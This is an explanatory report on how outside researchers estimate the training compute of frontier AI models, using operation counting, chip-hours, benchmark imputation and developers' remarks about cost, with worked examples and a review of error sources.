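# Can independent researchers reliably estimate frontier AI training compute from public evidence?

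## What is training compute, and why do outsiders have to estimate it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Newer models outperform older ones mainly because developers use more compute and have found better ways to design and train models. Because compute is a single number, lawmakers and researchers have used it as a rough proxy for what a model can do. *Measuring Training Compute*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, accepts this use until more direct measures mature. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Several laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, known as a compute threshold.

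Training compute figures also help show how fast AI can advance. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that if compute drives most of the progress, the time it takes to build chip factories, data centers and power grids limits the pace. If better methods drive it, progress could be much faster. Most leading developers do not publish the figures that would help settle this, so outside researchers estimate them from model details, test scores, chip sales, spending, satellite images and power supply.

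### Operations, chips and number formats

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time while the model processes examples, and each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. Each addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the largest public database of training compute, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, as chip makers do when they state the speed of their products. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest training run in its database, for xAI's model Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a 5 followed by 26 zeros.

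FLOP measures the number of operations and FLOP/s the number per second, but many writers use "FLOPs" for both. Developers train on specialized chips, mostly Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's. Nvidia's H100 has a maximum speed of just under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a common 16-bit format. Training runs fall well short of the maximum because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The share of the maximum that a run achieves is its utilization, and Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50 percent. At 40 percent, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and 32,000 of them would need about three months.

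The format matters because many chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer binary digits, or bits. Halving the bits reduces precision but roughly doubles the speed, so the same chips can perform about twice as many operations in a month in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Developers typically trained in 32-bit formats before 2019 and later moved to 16-bit and in some cases 8-bit ones. Epoch AI counts operations in any format equally, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers do the same. This keeps the counting simple, but an outsider who knows the hardware and guesses the wrong format can already be off by a factor of 2.

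Companies own or rent many types of chip, so researchers need a common unit to measure whole fleets. They usually use the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100, and convert other chips according to their maximum 8-bit speed.

### What belongs in the count

Training has two phases. In pretraining, the first and usually longer phase, the model learns from a vast body of data, mainly text. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

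For years estimators could ignore post-training because most language models received about 100 times more compute in pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers developed ways to get much more out of post-training, enough to match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustrative figures, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, instead of $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining if it had followed the roughly hundredfold growth of each earlier GPT generation, so an estimate based on that trend would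 have been far too high.

Even someone with full access to a developer's records has to decide what counts as training compute. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude versions of a model that the developer discards and calculations that chips repeat only to save memory. An estimate based on chip-hours may well include both, because the chips still did that work. Epoch AI raises a harder case, in which a developer trains a large model and uses it to write training text for a smaller one. It is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one, and careful estimators could reach very different totals.

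### Four quantities that people call "compute"

Thresholds usually refer to the compute used in the final training run, measured in FLOP. That run produces the released model and includes its post-training.

Developers use much more compute for all their research than for final training runs. Before a final run, researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the final runs' share for three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to final runs of released models. The shares were 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. These are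 shares of spending. Final runs' share of the actual operations is probably somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

Total capacity describes how fast a company could compute at a given moment, but not what it computed. OpenAI has reported that the data centers it rents had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the last figure corresponds to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Chip ownership is a poor guide to the capacity a company has for its own work, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, while Google, which owned around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, devotes about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business.

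Inference compute is the capacity that runs finished models to answer users' requests. It uses the same kinds of chips as training, and some of it is outside the developer's own fleet. Microsoft, for instance, runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting those chips would raise OpenAI's total by around 25 percent, and by 50 percent at most.

Confusing these quantities can cause far larger errors than faulty arithmetic. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and the facilities behind it between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s costs roughly $100 million to $200 million at 40 percent utilization and the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. One quarter's spending would pay for roughly fifty or more such runs, so outsiders can infer very little about the size of any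 one run from the company's bills alone.

### How disclosure shrank

OpenAI said in a 2020 blog post that it had trained iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). Epoch AI used that figure to estimate the training compute at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming a number format and 30 percent utilization. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Epoch AI had only second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run, and it places its estimate in its least certain category.

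Smaller companies also stopped disclosing training compute. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which records this change, scores developers on 100 questions about what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop reflects a harder test, since 55 of the questions were new and others had become stricter. Of 13 companies, only IBM and Writer, a firm that builds models for businesses, disclosed the compute of the final training run. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine compute questions. The developers whose models probably took the most compute revealed the least about it. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies deliberately withhold this information because they see compute as a competitive advantage.

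The documents that used to include such details also became scarcer. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model of 2025, and Google was late with the one for Gemini 2.5, as Stanford University (2025) noted when it announced the index. By 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training durations for several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). Those are the main inputs for calculating training compute directly. In December 2026, Ritchie went through a timeline of leading models and found no company-reported compute figures, and almost no outside estimates, even crude ones, for models from the preceding year. Ritchie adds that the companies know the figures because they need them for reports to regulators.

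A partial exception came that same month, on December 4, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models, and that most of those released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them much less. McCandlish conceded that saying so hurts the company competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. McCandlish gave only an upper limit and did not name the models it covers.

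Developers have disclosed more about the other quantities. OpenAI has published its computing capacity in gigawatts, and MiniMax and Z.ai have published their research spending. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how they divide their compute among different kinds of work, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own division. As of late 2026, outsiders can often learn more about a developer's computing hardware as a whole than about any single model it trained.

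### Who makes the estimates, and how they state their errors

Most published estimates trace back to Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2021. Its database covers more than 3,200 models from 1950 onward, and it keeps separate datasets on chip sales, chip owners and data centers. In September 2026 it added estimates of how much capacity five leading developers use, which it presented in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Stanford's annual AI Index and the British government cite its work, and the website Our World in Data charts its numbers. Epoch accepts donations, sells custom research and briefings, and publishes a list of its funders. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, covers the chip industry and the data centers that AI companies build. Academics also contribute, sometimes through Epoch, as the graduate students Denain and Wu have done. Individuals post detailed calculations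 on forums such as LessWrong, often stating their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

Estimators usually state their uncertainty as a multiple because they typically calculate training compute by multiplying several uncertain inputs, such as the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and the errors multiply too. "Within a factor of 3" means the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times it. For an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶.

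Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, each with a 90% interval. If the grades are sound, the true value should fall inside the interval nine times out of ten.

| Grade | Error factor | Range for an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 10 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
| Speculative | 31 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

The top of a speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom, but this uncertainty is less severe relative to how fast training compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, an error factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, a factor of 10 about 17 months, and a factor of 31 a little over two years. However, the intervals reflect the estimators' own judgment, and only figures disclosed by those who hold the information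 can show whether nine in ten intervals contain the true value.

### Three tests of reliability

Training compute estimates have three uses with quite different requirements, and whether an error of a factor of 3 or 10 is tolerable depends on the use.

The trend test is whether estimates get the growth of training compute right over several years. It is the easiest test to pass because errors in different directions tend to cancel across many models, and overestimating every model by the same factor would not change the growth rate. Epoch AI can therefore estimate fivefold annual growth with a 90% interval of only four to six times, although many of the individual estimates are much less certain. Errors that change over time can still distort the trend. Ritchie reports that about half of the models are missing from Our World in Data's chart of training compute because nobody can estimate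 them, and the gaps are mostly among the newest leading systems.

The threshold test is whether a given model lies above or below a fixed amount of compute. How accurate an estimate must be depends on how far it is from the threshold. An estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP puts a model clearly above a threshold of 10²⁶ if it is good to within a factor of 3, but not if it is good only to within a factor of 10. Vladimir Nesov, who posts such calculations on LessWrong, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov concluded in a reply to backslashN that several of them had probably stayed below 10²⁶. Nesov now guessed that training had used half as much hardware and 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic, which together make the total four times smaller. A fourfold error on one model hardly matters for a trend line, but here a fourfold revision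 moved the estimates from above the threshold to below it.

The concealment test is whether outsiders would notice a large training run that someone wants to hide. Most estimates begin with a model that its developer has announced. Epoch AI's count of models above various compute levels covers only publicly announced models for which it can produce an estimate. Many runs never lead to an announced model, even when the developer has no intent to deceive. In December 2026, Anthropic published a chart of its models' progress that included three unreleased internal models, dating from August, September and November, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported. A count of released models would have missed all three. To find a secret run, an outsider has to start from chips, buildings and electricity, then work out which of many possible uses they serve.

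## How is training compute calculated from published details?

Outsiders can calculate a model's training compute in two ways if its developer publishes enough details. Operation counting uses the model's size and the amount of data it processed. The hardware-time method uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The two methods share almost no inputs, so if a developer publishes the details for both, outsiders can check one result against the other.

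### Operation counting

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. In each layer, the chips multiply the incoming numbers by the layer's parameters and add up the products. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP to process one token, a step researchers call the forward pass.

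During training, the software compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, then works backward through the layers to find out how to reduce the error. In each layer, this backward pass takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward one. One gives the adjustment to the layer's parameters. The other gives the share of the error that came from the layer before, so that the software can continue there. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N FLOP per token, and both passes together take 6N. For a model that processes D tokens in training, this gives the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

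training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Developers use the formula too. OpenAI applied it in its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and *ÜberWeb* (2026) still treats it as the standard approximation. If a developer does not state the number of tokens, an outsider can sometimes calculate it by multiplying the number of training steps by the tokens per step.

The formula leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. This omitted compute grows with the length of the text. OpenAI ignored it because it was typically less than 10 percent of the total in the models being compared. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), that share halves when a model has eight times as many parameters, provided that the model's proportions and the length of the text stay the same.

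Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published every input. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of pretraining data:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same figure, 3.8 × 10²⁵. This is weak evidence that the formula is accurate, since Meta may well have used it too. A better test is to add the attention computation that the formula leaves out. For passages of 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of pretraining, this adds about 4 percent to the forward pass. At 131,072 tokens it would add 67 percent, but Meta used passages longer than 8,192 tokens for only about 800 billion tokens near the end. Even if all of those had been at the maximum length, the formula would be less than 8 percent too low.

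Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter to process every token. Many other models use a mixture-of-experts design. Their layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N in the formula has to be the number of parameters used per token, called active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts and to one more that processes every token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so an estimate based on its full size would be 18 times too high. The active share also varies between models. It was about 9 percent in the previous version, DeepSeek-V2, which used 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters, compared with 5.5 percent in DeepSeek-V3.

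### The hardware-time method

A chip's maximum speed multiplied by the length of the run gives the most operations that it could have performed. Multiplying by the number of chips and by their utilization gives the training compute:

training compute = chips × maximum FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

GPT-4 is the best-known case, and a difficult one, because OpenAI has published none of these inputs. Transformer cites leaked data, analyzed by SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The A100 is the Nvidia generation before the H100 and has a maximum speed of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Secondhand reports put utilization at roughly one third. With 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, the calculation is:

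25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 1/3 × 8.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result moves in proportion to each input:

| Inputs | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 25,000 chips, 95 days, one-third utilization, 16-bit | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Same, but 90 or 100 days | 2.0 or 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Same, but 20,000 chips | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Same, but 30 or 50 percent utilization | 1.9 or 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Same, but a number format that runs at half the speed | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
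| Low combination: 20,000 chips, 90 days, 30 percent | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| High combination: 25,000 chips, 100 days, 50 percent | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

If the run used 16-bit arithmetic, even the low and high combinations differ by a factor of only about 2.3. The larger doubt is whether the reports are right. Most of them lead back to SemiAnalysis, so their agreement adds little evidence. The firm's original article, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), says its information was gathered "from many sources" but does not name them in the introduction. A year later, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), also for SemiAnalysis, put the total at 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP but the number of chips at about 20,000. With that many chips, utilization would have to be about 42 percent to reach the same total, so at least one of the reported inputs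 must be wrong.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided some rough support in March 2024. *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog* (Smith and Bonshor, 2024) reports that Huang said the largest current model had 1.8 trillion parameters and that a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need 30 billion seconds to train it, which makes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He also said that 8,000 chips of the H100's generation could train it in 90 days, which comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. Patel and Nishball give GPT-4 the same number of parameters, so Huang was probably talking about GPT-4 or a very similar model. Nvidia sold the chips and was in a position to know, although it could also have taken the model's size from published rumors.

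Researchers use GPT-4 as a yardstick, so any error in its compute estimate carries into other calculations. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the capacity of one Microsoft site in Atlanta at 23 such runs a month. The low combination in the table would raise that figure to more than 30.

### Both methods on one model

DeepSeek published the inputs for both methods in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 37 billion active parameters and processed 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, so operation counting gives:

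6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reported that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has slower connections between chips than the H100 but the same maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic. In that many hours, the chips could have performed at most 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by this maximum gives a utilization of about 33 percent, which is within the typical range of 30 to 50 percent.

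This is evidence because the result could easily have been implausible. If DeepSeek had reported only a third of its chip-hours and everything else correctly, the implied utilization would have been about 99 percent, which no large training run achieves. If it had reported only a third of its tokens, the implied utilization would have been 11 percent, very low for a company that had worked so hard on efficiency. DeepSeek also released the model, so anyone can count the parameters. However, a developer that understated both its tokens and chip-hours by the same factor would pass the utilization check.

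*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar estimate without starting from DeepSeek's token count. It used a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens, and predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. That was close, but the rule cannot replace a published token count. According to *ÜberWeb*, Alibaba trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 tokens per parameter.

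DeepSeek's engineers later published measurements from the training system. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports about 250 billion operations per token, whereas operation counting with 6 × N gives 222 billion. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the reported figure comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so operation counting was about 11 percent too low. Attention accounts for nearly all of the difference.

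Zhao and colleagues also measured a utilization of 38.9 percent, higher than the 33 percent that outsiders would calculate. The omitted attention computation explains most of this gap too. The rest arises because the 2.788 million chip-hours include 124,000 that DeepSeek spent after the main pretraining, while the 14.8 trillion tokens exclude those processed in that time. The measured speed also fits the original report. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, 2,048 chips would need 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, to process 14.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek had reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining. All of these numbers come from one company, but it would be hard to invent so many consistent ones.

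None of this settles the dispute over how many chips DeepSeek owned in total, because the reported hours cover only this model's official training, not earlier research or small-scale experiments.

### The main sources of error

When the inputs are public, the arithmetic is accurate to within 10 or 15 percent. Larger errors come from details that the developer left out or an outside researcher misread.

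| Source of error | Method affected | Usual size |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed utilization | Hardware-time | Factor of up to 1.3 |
| Wrong number format | Hardware-time | Factor of 2, sometimes 4 |
| Repeated data | Operation counting | Number of passes through the data |
| Interruptions and restarts | Hardware-time | Around 10 percent |
| Experiments and failed runs included in chip-hours | Hardware-time | Factor of 1.2 to 4 |
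| Unreported post-training | Both | Under 1 percent for DeepSeek-V3, factor of 2 or more for some newer models |
| Base model left out | Both | Can exceed a factor of 100 |

Meta achieved 38 to 43 percent hardware utilization with Llama 3.1 405B, and Patel and Nishball report up to 40 percent in 16-bit arithmetic for models with a trillion parameters. An outsider who assumes 40 percent will therefore rarely be off by more than a third. Epoch AI's guide to filling gaps in its database, *Estimation*, still recommends counting operations where the details allow it, because that method doesn't require guessing utilization.

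When documentation is sparse, a wrong guess about the number format can throw off the compute estimate by more than the usual factor of 2. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports a week of training on one V100 chip but not the number format or whether training used the chip's faster circuits for matrix arithmetic. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at up to a factor of 4.

An estimate can be wrong even when the number format is known. DeepSeek did most of its matrix arithmetic in 8-bit, but its chips ran at less than a fifth of their maximum 8-bit speed. An outsider who knew the format and assumed 35 percent utilization, the highest that Patel and Nishball report for 8-bit training, would have estimated 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the total calculated from DeepSeek's measurements.

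The D in the formula is the number of tokens the model processed, but a developer may publish only the size of the dataset. If the model went through the data three times, an estimate based on the dataset's size will be a third of the correct figure. The ratio of tokens processed to dataset size is not always a whole number, because developers can change the mix of data during training. During Llama 3.1's pretraining, for example, Meta increased the share of mathematical text and reduced the share of material it had found to be lower quality.

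Large training runs stop often. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, yet the system spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. Bigger clusters fail more often. Patel and Nishball estimate that a new cluster of 100,000 H100s would have its first failure from a faulty network link after about 26 minutes. If the software saves the model every 100 steps and each step takes two seconds, a failure loses at most a little over three minutes of work. With a failure every 26 minutes, that is up to an eighth of the run, not counting restart time. Patel and Nishball add that most leading developers can now restore the model from other chips' memory and lose only one step.

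An outsider also needs to know how the developer measured utilization. Meta's figure of 38 to 43 percent applies only while the system was running, so multiplying it by calendar days would count interruptions as training and make the estimate up to 11 percent too high.

Experiments and failed runs matter when a developer reports the chip-hours of a whole project. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They based the range on evidence about older models, such as GPT-3, and on Meta's general infrastructure. Denain and Wu's more recent figures suggest a larger gap for a company's research as a whole.

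Post-training took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, so leaving it out would hardly have changed the estimate. But Transformer reported that by 2025 effective post-training was becoming comparable in cost to pretraining. If a model's post-training uses as much compute as its pretraining, an estimate that counts only pretraining is half the true total.

Post-training compute is also harder to count, because the model often generates its own training data and the developer discards most of it. For many of Llama 3.1's post-training examples, Meta had the model write 10 to 30 answers to the same prompt and kept the best one. Writing an answer takes forward passes, at 2N FLOP per token. If the answers are equally long, each token Meta kept took 20N to 60N FLOP to produce and another 6N to train on. The standard formula includes only the 6N, so it would give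 between about a quarter and an eleventh of the actual compute for this stage.

**Base models.** Many developers start from an existing model and train it further. Epoch AI includes the base model's pretraining in the total and records the later fine-tuning separately. An estimate based only on the last stage can miss nearly all of the compute. For DeepSeek-V3, counting only post-training would give a total that is too low by a factor of more than 500. Even V3's full count of 2.788 million chip-hours leaves out the training of a separate R1-series reasoning model, whose output DeepSeek used to train V3.

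## What can be inferred when a developer publishes almost nothing?

Developers that withhold the inputs for a direct calculation still publish test scores and prices, and occasionally let slip what a model cost. Anyone can also time how fast a model answers. Researchers have tried to estimate training compute from each of these. Their errors are larger than those of a direct calculation, and harder to measure because most of the true figures are still secret.

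### Test scores

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. Models with more training compute tend to score higher, so a score is a clue to compute. The usual way of turning that clue into a number is benchmark imputation. Epoch AI starts with models whose compute it knows and collects their scores on many benchmarks, such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. For each benchmark it fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off near full marks. A simple curve of this kind is:

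score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (log C − m)))

Here C is training compute, m is the value of log C at which a model gets half the questions right, and k sets the steepness. To estimate an unknown model, Epoch goes the other way, from the score to the compute:

log C = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Epoch makes a separate estimate from each benchmark and takes the median, so one unusual score has little effect. The method works best in the middle of the curve. If going from 50 to 55 percent requires doubling the compute, going from 90 to 95 percent requires multiplying it by about 13, so a small anomaly in a high score causes a large error in the estimate.

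Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute is known. It left some of them out, refit the curves, and estimated the omitted models' compute from their scores alone. In one test it left out all three sizes of Llama 3, and in another only the largest.

| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
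| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3, smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3, middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3, largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

The mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that uses no information about how a developer trained the model, but the result rests on seven estimates of six models from three companies. If the method missed by more than a factor of 5 a quarter of the time, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing no such miss in seven independent estimates.

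The method is meant for companies that don't publish their training details, but Epoch tested it on Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which do, because it could check those answers. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which scored unusually well for the little compute it used, so the curve overestimated its compute. If OpenAI or Anthropic trains more efficiently than the companies that publish, estimates of its models will be too high for the same reason. Epoch tried to limit this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

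Benchmark imputation can also give too low an estimate, as it did for GPT-4.5, where it gave 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It based the number of chips on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another firm's estimate. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, that comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or two to nine times the imputed figure.

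OpenAI has confirmed neither estimate. The hardware estimate is too high if part of the site was used for other work, and the imputed one is too low if GPT-4.5 scored badly for its size. There is some reason to think it did. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. The hardware estimate seems the better guide, since it doesn't depend on how well the training went. The choice of estimate determines whether GPT-4.5 is placed above or below 10²⁶ FLOP.

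### Why test scores stopped working

Since September 2024, leading developers have released reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Their scores depend partly on how much compute they use during the test, which curves fitted to older models don't account for. Their post-training also replaces much of the pretraining they would otherwise need, so the old curves could overstate their training compute about tenfold. Epoch therefore gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues only that each probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, because each probably builds on a model at least as capable as earlier ones of that scale and both companies had enough chips.

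The curves also become less accurate for ordinary models over time. As training methods improve, a given score takes less compute, so a curve based on last year's models overestimates the compute used for this year's. Epoch declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason, although it isn't a reasoning model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a finding that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months, which would be a factor of almost 11 in a year. Training compute need not fall as fast as size, because developers can train small models on more data, but even a fraction of that drift would far exceed the factor of 2.2 from Epoch's test.

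Researchers could in principle fit new curves to recent reasoning models. They would need a good number of models with known pretraining and post-training compute, and few developers publish both figures.

### Remarks about cost

Companies that won't disclose training compute sometimes discuss training cost. In early 2025 the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and "cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train" (quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, 2025).

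Money converts into compute through the price of a chip-hour:

training compute = cost ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × maximum FLOP/s × utilization

"A few tens of millions" could reasonably mean anything from $20 million to $90 million. With H100s at 40 percent utilization, $20 million buys about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at $3 per chip-hour, and $90 million buys about 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at $1.50. Epoch AI estimated a similar range, 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and lists the model at 3.4 × 10²⁵. That much compute would cost about $48 million at $2 per chip-hour.

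A ninefold range is fairly narrow for an estimate based on one vague sentence. Most of the range comes from the word "few", and a developer could remove that uncertainty by stating the amount. It is also unclear what the money paid for. The final run used less compute than estimated if the sum included experiments, while the total was larger if Anthropic built on an earlier model and counted only the new work. The statement about 10²⁶ FLOP is more useful because it sets an upper limit without requiring a conversion from money to compute.

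Epoch has used other remarks in the same way. For Mistral Large, by the French developer Mistral, it combined a known training cost with the rental prices of the cloud company Scaleway and got 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The startup Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4. Applying that percentage to Epoch's own figure for GPT-4 gives 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch entered 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, because Inflection's previous model had used that much and the new one was better.

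The Inflection estimate can be no better than the one for GPT-4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 depends on a longer chain of inferences. Epoch estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on test scores and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost tens of millions of dollars, which is much the same as what the company later said about 3.7. Epoch then reasoned that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of 3.5 Sonnet, and that Opus 4, as the larger model, probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

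### Price, speed and memory for facts

A model's price and speed provide some evidence of its size. A model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter to process each token, or 2 million FLOP per active parameter for a million input tokens. An H100 that costs $2 an hour and runs at half its maximum 8-bit speed performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. If a company charges $1 per million input tokens and makes no profit on them, the model could have up to 900 billion active parameters. If three quarters of the price is margin, the limit is 225 billion.

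Researchers can also estimate a model's size from how fast it generates text. To generate each token, the chips have to read the parameters they use from memory, so a larger model is slower on the same hardware. For instance, GPT-5 seemed too fast to be larger than GPT-4.5. But a large model can be made faster by storing its parameters in fewer bits or by running it on newer servers, which link 72 chips where older ones linked 8. Li puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of 2 or more, because outsiders don't know the hardware, the number format or how many users share the chips at once.

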